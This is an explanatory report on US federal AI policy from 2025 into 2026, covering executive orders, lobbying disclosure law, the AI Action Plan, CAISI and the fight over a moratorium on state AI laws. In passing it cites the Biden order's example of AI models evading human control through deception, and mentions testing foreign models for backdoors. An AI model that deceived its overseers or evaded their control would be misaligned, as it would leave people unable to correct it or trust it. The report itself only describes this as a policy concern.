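# US federal policy on AI regulation since 2025 and the influence of industry lobbying

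## How Washington can regulate AI, how companies press it, and where policy stood in January 2025

The US government tries to steer how companies develop and sell AI systems through statutes, presidential orders, agency rules and informal agreements. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Presidents and agencies have made most federal policy on these models, and state legislatures have written much of the binding law. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he repealed Joe Biden's AI order, and his administration then tried to stop states from making their own rules. In 2026 the administration began to intervene in the release of individual models while still rejecting binding regulation.

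Throughout, AI companies' executives met officials, their lobbyists worked on bills, and the companies and their investors gave money to election committees and to funds connected with the president. It is hard to tell whether this pressure explains the course of policy, partly because US disclosure law requires detailed reporting of some kinds of influence and very little of others.

### Four routes to a federal rule

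The government can act on AI developers by statute, executive order, agency rule or voluntary agreement. A statute is the strongest of these and the slowest to make. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, which for most subjects takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The president must then sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Only another statute can repeal it, though a court can strike it down as unconstitutional and some statutes have an expiry date.

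An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them. An order can impose duties on a private company only if a statute already gives the president that power. A new president can "immediately revoke, modify, or supersede" a predecessor's orders, in the research service's words, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* Congress can also override an order, but only if the president was using power that Congress had delegated, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. This seldom happens while the president who issued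 the order is in office, because the president can veto the overriding bill.

Agency rules bind companies directly if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes written comments and responds to the main ones when it issues the final rule. Repealing the rule normally requires the same steps, which take months at least, and opponents can sue over the result. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees. An agency can drop a proposal that is not yet final without going through this process.

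A voluntary agreement needs no legal authority, and officials can arrange one in weeks. It creates no legal duty, so a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment at most, and either side can withdraw at any time.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted more than 149 key state laws on AI and its risks, enacted in at least 40 states between 2019 and July 2025. To set a single national standard, the federal government has to displace, or preempt, such laws. Its power to do so comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where a court infers that it does, for example because nobody could obey both the state law and the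 federal one.

An executive order cannot achieve either on its own. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, points out that an order is not a "law" enacted by Congress and that a president generally cannot preempt state laws by decree. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but the Brennan Center notes that an order does not create a right to sue. The department needs a legal claim that doesn't depend on the order, such as that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or burdens interstate commerce more than the Constitution allows, and a judge decides whether the claim is valid. An agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority that Congress gave it, and a court can review whether it stayed within that authority.

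### What companies must disclose, and what stays hidden

Legally, lobbying is direct contact with officials to influence policy, and it is the best-documented way companies press their case. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a person as a lobbyist for a client if they are paid, contact covered officials more than once, and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for this work. A company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter. Each quarter, registrants report their lobbyists' names, the specific issues and bills they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their lobbying income or expenses.

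These reports omit much that is useful for studying AI policy. They name the agency a company lobbied but not the official. They give one spending total for the quarter, so a large technology company's figure combines AI with tax, trade and every other issue it lobbies on. Companies need not disclose whether they wanted a bill to pass or fail. If a company advertises to urge citizens to contact their representatives, the Act's standard accounting method excludes the cost of the advertising space from the total. Contacts count only if they are with covered officials, who include the president, White House staff, political appointees, members of Congress and their aides. Most senior career civil servants, who often draft the rules, are not covered.

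A trade association that lobbies for AI developers files lobbying disclosures under its own name. It must identify a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning or directing it.

The reports that registrants file are fairly reliable. In its annual audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) sampled 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of all such filings. Reports were less reliable on lobbyists' previous government posts, which about 22 percent may not have disclosed properly. The audit's larger limit is that it examines only people who registered, and the law does not require GAO to look for those who should have registered but didn't. The US Attorney's Office in Washington enforces the law, and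 in February 2026 it had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals on the work.

Comments on proposed rules are in some ways more revealing, because a company has to set out its position and reasons. When the Commerce Department proposed an AI reporting rule in September 2024, it said it would publish every comment except passages that the sender marked and justified as confidential business information. Think tanks also submit comments, and the Center for Data Innovation posted its response, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), on its website.

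Separate rules govern campaign money. A corporation may not give its own funds to a candidate for federal office, but it may sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects limited donations from staff and shareholders and passes them on in limited amounts. It may also give without limit to a super PAC, which can raise and spend any sum on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs must name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year, in reports that the Federal Election Commission publishes. Because of gaps in the reporting calendar, voters in a primary sometimes learn who paid for the advertisements only after the vote.

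Nonprofits create a bigger gap in disclosure. "Social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may spend on elections if politics is not their main purpose, and they generally do not have to tell the public who funds them. They can also give to super PACs, which then report the nonprofit as the donor, so the public does not learn who funded the nonprofit unless those funders choose to identify themselves.

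Other gifts go to funds connected with a president personally. An inaugural committee, which pays for the ceremonies and parties around a swearing-in, may accept donations of any size from US companies and citizens. It must report donors of $200 or more within 90 days of the event. Presidential library foundations have no similar duty to publish their donors, but registered lobbyists and their employers must file reports twice a year on payments of $200 or more to either kind of fund. They must also report payments to bodies that a senior official set up, controls or designates. A chief executive who gives from a private fortune and is not a registered lobbyist does not have to file these reports. Even for those who do, a gift is not necessarily reportable just because an official asked for it, since the House guidance calls for "some further role" by the official.

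Personal access leaves the smallest public record. The guidance gives the example of a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a Pentagon official. If lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of the executive's time, the company includes the plane ticket and a share of the salary in its quarterly total but does not name the executive. No law requires a president to publish a list of such meetings. The Obama and Biden administrations voluntarily released most White House visitor logs, while Trump's first administration stopped doing so in 2017. The logs would not include phone calls or dinners elsewhere. The public mostly learns of these contacts when a participant or the White House decides to mention them. For instance, a White House fact sheet reported that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris convened the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft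 and OpenAI in May 2023, and that a meeting on cybersecurity followed at the companies' request.

### Federal policy under Biden

That fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced the Biden administration's first agreement with frontier developers. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. They promised to test models before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to use a model. The other pledges covered outside reports of security flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting on models' capabilities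 and limits, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company earned a point wherever its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had complied. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

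A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, so the score for weight security in particular may be too harsh. The study's criticism of the agreement itself does not depend on the scores. The White House created no way to monitor the promises, and outsiders could not tell which of them had changed a company's behaviour.

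Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 placed a duty on private developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be made to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

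Since nobody can measure such abilities before training a model, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By public estimates, no model released up to then had used that much. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days.

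Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they secured both the runs and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order did not require a licence to train a model. It set no minimum test score, and a developer could release a model without approval even after reporting bad results.

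The legal basis explains some of this modesty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president keep industry ready to supply national defence. One section lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industrial base. To justify using it on AI, Commerce argued in the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that military suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and how safe and secure they were. That argument supports collecting reports, but it would not have supported a power to block a release, for which Biden would have needed another statute.

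One weakness of the act is that most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), those powers expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress extended them that November, but only to the end of January 2026. By August 2026, the expiry date was September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Trump administration has made wide use of the act, and turned to it in October 2026 to raise fuel output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production*).

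Commerce collected its first reports through a mandatory survey sent to developers on January 26, 2024. The rule it proposed that September would have required quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The comment period closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

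The order also led to a new testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris announced on November 1, 2023, at the international AI summit in Bletchley Park, England, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The department's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), lists the institute's tasks as developing standards for testing models, providing places to test them, and evaluating the most advanced ones. The institute could not require developers to hand over models, but OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release.

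When Trump took office on January 20, 2025, Congress had not written the reporting duty or the institute into law. He revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day, which removed the instruction for Commerce to write its unfinished rule. The companies' 2023 promises remained formally in place, as Wang and colleagues note, but there was still no one to check whether the companies kept them.

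## January to July 2025: repeal of the Biden order and the AI Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14148 cancelled dozens of Biden's actions, including his AI order, which it did not replace. The AI order was item (ggg) on the list of cancelled actions, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of federal AI law.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) refers to Biden's order as already revoked, although some accounts call the new order the repeal. The new order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

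The order required senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and, within 180 days, to write an action plan. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate, had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

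None of this imposed duties on private companies, and it removed few, because Biden's order had required little of them beyond reports on large training runs and computing clusters. Trump's January order also said that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and in July the administration made that idea a condition of federal contracts.

### David Sacks and the ethics waivers

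The order assigned the action plan to the president's science adviser, the national security adviser and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a new post for which Trump had chosen David Sacks. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular among technology investors.

Sacks joined as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may keep outside jobs and are expected to work no more than 130 days a year. Federal criminal law bars such employees, like other officials, from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June. It based the waivers on sales of some holdings and a judgement that the rest were too small to be likely to affect Sacks's work.

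Critics, including the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, objected that an active investor was helping to write policy for the industries he invested in. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks, directly or through Craft, still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of which had ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. A spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. He left the post in March 2026.

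The number of holdings shows how widely Sacks could have gained from a policy that helped AI companies in general, but not that he chose any policy for that reason. The waivers made his participation lawful without establishing that the investments had no influence on it.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign governments on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* led with his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

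He made four points about US policy. The first was that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the US the preferred partner of other countries. He then warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said American AI would stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship. Finally, he said the administration would favour workers, because AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings".

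In the speech, Vance also warned that the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He criticised two EU laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle content, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Broadband Breakfast reported that the US then declined to join the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and safe AI, which scores of countries signed, including China.

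Vance also argued, in a captioned video on Dailymotion, that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This worry is reasonable because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue than a startup can. But large companies also ask for rules to be removed, and the same question applies to those requests. Vance did promise that US law would keep "big tech, little tech" and other developers on a level playing field.

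### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

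CAISI's listed tasks changed less than its name. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers to national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also help industry develop voluntary standards. The center stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and gained no power to require developers to submit models.

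Two of CAISI's tasks were a change of direction. It had to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses such as backdoors and for "malign foreign influence". It also had to represent the US abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, an unusual role for a testing laboratory.

Supporters of AI safeguards took the announcement fairly well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for them, described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

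### The Action Plan of July 23

The administration published the plan on schedule. According to Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan*, the 28-page document contains more than 90 federal actions and was drafted mainly by Dean Ball, then an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Trump presented it in Washington at an event hosted by Sacks's podcast *All-In* and the Hill and Valley Forum, a network that connects technology investors with politicians.

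IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the plan has no legal force and no direct authority even over federal agencies. The three executive orders Trump signed the same day do bind agencies.

Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the acting national security adviser, Marco Rubio, signed the introduction to the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025). They compare the competition over AI to the space race and argue that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. They expect AI to bring new materials and drugs, new forms of education and media, and high-paying jobs building its infrastructure. They reject regulation at this stage because they think it would smother a young technology. In a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI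 Action Plan* (2025), Sacks added that the US must win the race to remain "the leading economic and military power".

The AI Action Plan presents China as the rival throughout. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contrasts stagnant US energy capacity since the 1970s with China's rapid expansion of its grid. It also warns that if the US doesn't sell its AI to willing countries, they will turn to its rivals. Staying ahead of China is a reason to deregulate, but also to restrict what China can buy, guard US laboratories against theft and test models for military uses, all of which the plan includes.

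#### What the plan removes

Under the plan, OMB would work with every agency to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and OSTP would invite businesses and the public to name such rules. The plan also proposes reviewing investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, opened under Biden, as well as the commission's final orders and settlements, for legal theories that unduly burden AI. The IAPP notes that changing a settled case is complex and requires a court's involvement, so a president cannot cancel a settlement alone.

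Data centres would get the most practical relief. The plan recommends exempting many projects from detailed environmental review, using a faster federal permitting process, loosening rules under clean air and water laws, and offering federal land. One of the three July orders put much of this into effect. It covers large data centres and the power plants and factories that supply them, and directs the Commerce Department to arrange financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives. It also revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure, which had been in force for six months.

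The plan also recommends restricting some federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. This was part of a campaign against state regulation that intensified later in the year.

#### What it adds

The clearest new demand on AI companies is political neutrality. The plan recommends that the government contract only with developers whose large language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" turned this recommendation into an instruction to agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

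The order required OMB to write guidance and agencies to then put compliance terms into new contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke those terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays to shut the system down. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing, for example, a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers), and can usually keep the model weights secret.

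The order places no obligations on developers that don't sell to the government. For those that do, it is hard to know what "neutral" means. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right, so vendors could reasonably wonder whether officials will test for balance or for answers they dislike. The order notably involved the government in the content of AI systems, even though the administration had objected to censorship and red tape.

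A related recommendation is that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

Most of the plan's other proposed requirements would apply to groups other than the AI laboratories. It proposes new export controls on components of chip-making machines and ways to check where advanced chips are. It would also require federally funded researchers to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their experiments. The third July order created a programme at Commerce to promote exports of complete "stacks" of American AI, from chips and models to applications, through consortia of companies.

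#### What it keeps on testing, biology and security

Although Vance had dismissed safety as a theme, the plan states that the most powerful AI systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to work with developers to test their models for these risks, and federal agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers for the work.

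The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It therefore recommends a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on how models work internally (interpretability), how to control AI systems and how to make them resist attack. It further recommends creating a centre for sharing information on AI security threats, setting standards for highly secure data centres and preparing agencies to respond when an AI system fails.

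The plan is stricter on biology. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious buyer could use it to build a dangerous virus. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Frontier developers face no equivalent requirement, even though the plan treats their models as a possible source of biological risk.

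Much of this continued Biden's policy. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces the provision on model testing to a similar one in the earlier National Security Memorandum on AI. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the sections on weapons risks and interpretability, and argued that giving the government the staff, expertise and authority to guard against these risks should have bipartisan support. But the IAPP observed that the plan relied heavily on NIST, whose funding and staff had been cut.

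### What the public and the companies asked for

OSTP had invited comments on the plan from February 6 to March 15, 2025, and in April it published 10,068 of them. Three groups of researchers analysed them.

In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organisations. Infrastructure appeared in 1,129 recommendations, security in 721 and evidence of AI's risks in 605. Frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and relations with other countries, and tended to avoid civil rights, ethics and evidence of risks. About 93 percent of all submissions came from individuals. More than 90 percent of those were very short, negative and without substantive proposals, and about 95 percent concerned copyright, often its effect on artists.

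Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the whole collection. The model assigned each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" (favoring speed and deregulation) or "safety advocate". After discarding 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, the researchers were left with 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They found that companies stressed American leadership and light regulation, while civil society stressed accountability, rights and ways to seek redress. Few companies called for binding safety rules, and Anthropic was the main exception.

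The close reading is more useful than the classification. The researchers put individuals, trade associations and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan into "civil society", so the category includes both the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and civil liberties groups. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85 percent of worldviews, but they could both be wrong where they agreed.

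The IAPP compared the comments of 755 organisations with the final plan. The plan included common requests for training for workers and students, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. It left out three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The plan does not mention copyright at all, although nearly all of the individuals who commented had raised it.

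The table compares the main requests of five companies with the plan. Most of the requests come from the submissions that Carvão and colleagues quote. "Refused" also covers requests that the plan does not address.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national standard in place of differing state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Funding pressure on states and a review by the communications regulator, but no proposed statute | Partly adopted |
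| No burdensome rules for developers based on speculative harms | Andreessen Horowitz | Repeal of rules that hinder AI, and no general safety duty on developers | Adopted |
| Support for open models and no export controls on their weights | Meta | Federal support for open models, with no new controls on weights | Adopted |
| Export restrictions on certain model weights | Anthropic | Nothing | Refused |
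| Preservation of the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | A central role for CAISI, its successor | Adopted |
| Government capacity to test powerful models for security risks | Anthropic | Tests by CAISI with developers and security agencies | Adopted |
| Mandatory tests if evidence shows critical national security risks | Anthropic | Testing in partnership with developers, with no requirement | Refused |
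| Help in protecting frontier laboratories from theft and misuse | Anthropic | Cooperation between developers, CAISI and security agencies | Adopted |
| Stronger chip controls and agreements with countries where smuggling is likely | Anthropic | Location checks, more monitoring and pressure on allies to align their controls | Partly adopted |
| Regulation in proportion to the risk of each use | Google | Standards for particular sectors, but no risk-based rules | Partly adopted |
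| Freedom to train models on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Nothing, though Trump supported a flexible approach in his launch speech | Refused |

Anthropic got much of what it asked for on building up the government's own abilities, but little of what it wanted in limits on developers. The other four got most of the restraint they wanted from federal agencies. They also got as much on state laws as the administration could offer without Congress, although the plan accepts states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

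These comments probably did not set the general direction of policy, because Trump had ordered the removal of "barriers" in January and Vance had attacked excessive regulation in Paris a month before the comment period closed. They are more likely to have influenced the plan's position on state law. The January order contains nothing about state law, four of the five companies raised it in March, and the plan addressed it in July. Officials could still have reached the same view independently or heard it from companies in private. It is hard to credit industry with the neutrality rule, because the IAPP found that only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority.

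Companies' written comments may also be a poor guide to how they persuade officials. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used AI models to extract and help classify the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the theory that industry captures regulators through public comments alone, by supplying more technical information than anyone else. They did not measure which comments officials used.

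## May to December 2025: the attempt to stop states from regulating AI

While officials were still drafting the Action Plan, House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, which the president could not do by executive order. They put a ten-year moratorium on enforcement into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill containing Trump's tax and spending programme. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025.

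### What the moratorium would have banned

The moratorium took up about three pages of a bill more than 1,000 pages long. Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time.

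The definition of an automated decision system covered much more than chatbots. It included any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that this could stop states from overseeing the formulas behind insurance prices and utility rates.

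One exception kept any provision that carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before the vote, along with the reference to interstate commerce, as the IAPP reported. A civil law survived only if it met three conditions at once:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and procurement in a way that helped people adopt it.
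- It put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard, a documentation duty or a tax, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law applied it equally to comparable systems without AI.
- Any fee it charged was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The allowance for general laws would have done little to protect them if a court read these conditions literally. A consumer protection law that treated AI like any other technology would not have qualified, because its main purpose was not to promote AI. A court might have decided that such a law did not regulate AI at all, but states would have had to litigate to find out.

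### How broadband grants came into it

Republicans chose the budget bill because a budget "reconciliation" bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority. They held 53 seats, short of the 60 votes usually needed. But the Byrd Rule lets any senator object to a provision in such a bill that is not really about the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes, as the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains.

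A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken the rule, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money. States would have to observe a ten-year "temporary pause" to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The bill would add $500 million to the program. To the surprise of many, the parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by lawyers at Covington.

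Senators then argued over how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Cantwell replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it applied to the whole program. The Commerce Department had committed the original money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. The text blocked new commitments under the whole BEAD statute until a state certified that it would comply. Under this reading, Utah, which already had a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of AI, could not have spent its $317 million even if it wanted none of the new money.

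Cruz revised the text in late June so that only states seeking part of the $500 million would face the condition. But on June 30, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) still listed the effect on existing BEAD funds as unresolved. Bullock later concluded that the final drafts put BEAD money at risk only for states that took a share of the $500 million.

### Who lobbied for and against it

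The large technology companies mostly left trade associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, to argue publicly for the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). INCOMPAS's members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied for the ban. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the effort divided the AI industry. The associations' lobbying reports show little about how hard each member pushed.

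Investors and officials supported the moratorium more openly. On June 25 Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, urged Republicans on social media to keep the provision. Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz shared posts supporting it the same day, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick also backed it. Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position". Kratsios also praised the idea, although a spokesperson for his office told Bloomberg Government that it had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill.

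The opposition was much broader. A letter from state legislators had 520 signatures, 260 from Republicans and 259 from Democrats. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did child-safety groups and the conservative Heritage Foundation. NASCIO (2025), the association of state governments' technology chiefs, published a joint letter on behalf of states, cities and counties. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the provision from a bill the governors otherwise supported.

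Republican leaders in Congress faced their most awkward opposition from populists in their own party who distrusted large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to strip the provision out. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the House bill containing the moratorium, then vowed to oppose it. Others had milder complaints, such as Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who thought ten years "might be a little long".

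### The "patchwork" argument

Supporters mainly argued that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state laws. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Kratsios argued that a national standard would help smaller companies most, presumably because they have fewer lawyers to track the differences. Lutnick and others added that the US needed the ban to stay ahead of its adversaries.

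Opponents replied that Congress had no national standard to replace the state laws. The governors objected to waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" while people were already at risk. They cited an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure rules, and asked Congress to let states remain "laboratories of democracy". They agreed that competition with China mattered, but did not think it justified giving up these protections.

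The reply is strong because the patchwork argument supports having one set of rules, and the moratorium would have created none. Sacks said he wanted a "moderate and innovation-friendly" federal regime, but the bill did not require Congress to write one. The ban might have made a federal law less likely, since companies already free of state rules would have had little reason to support one. Supporters could reasonably answer that older laws on fraud or discrimination cover many harms from AI. That answer depended on the moratorium's exception for general laws, which became the main dispute in the bill's last days.

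### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the vote of July 1

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the ban partly because her state had a new law protecting musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemption applied only if a law dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

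The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, defended the text in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* as clarifying that ordinary consumer protection and civil rights laws would survive. The Institute for Law & AI thought the text would probably fail to protect even the laws its drafters had in mind and would cause much litigation.

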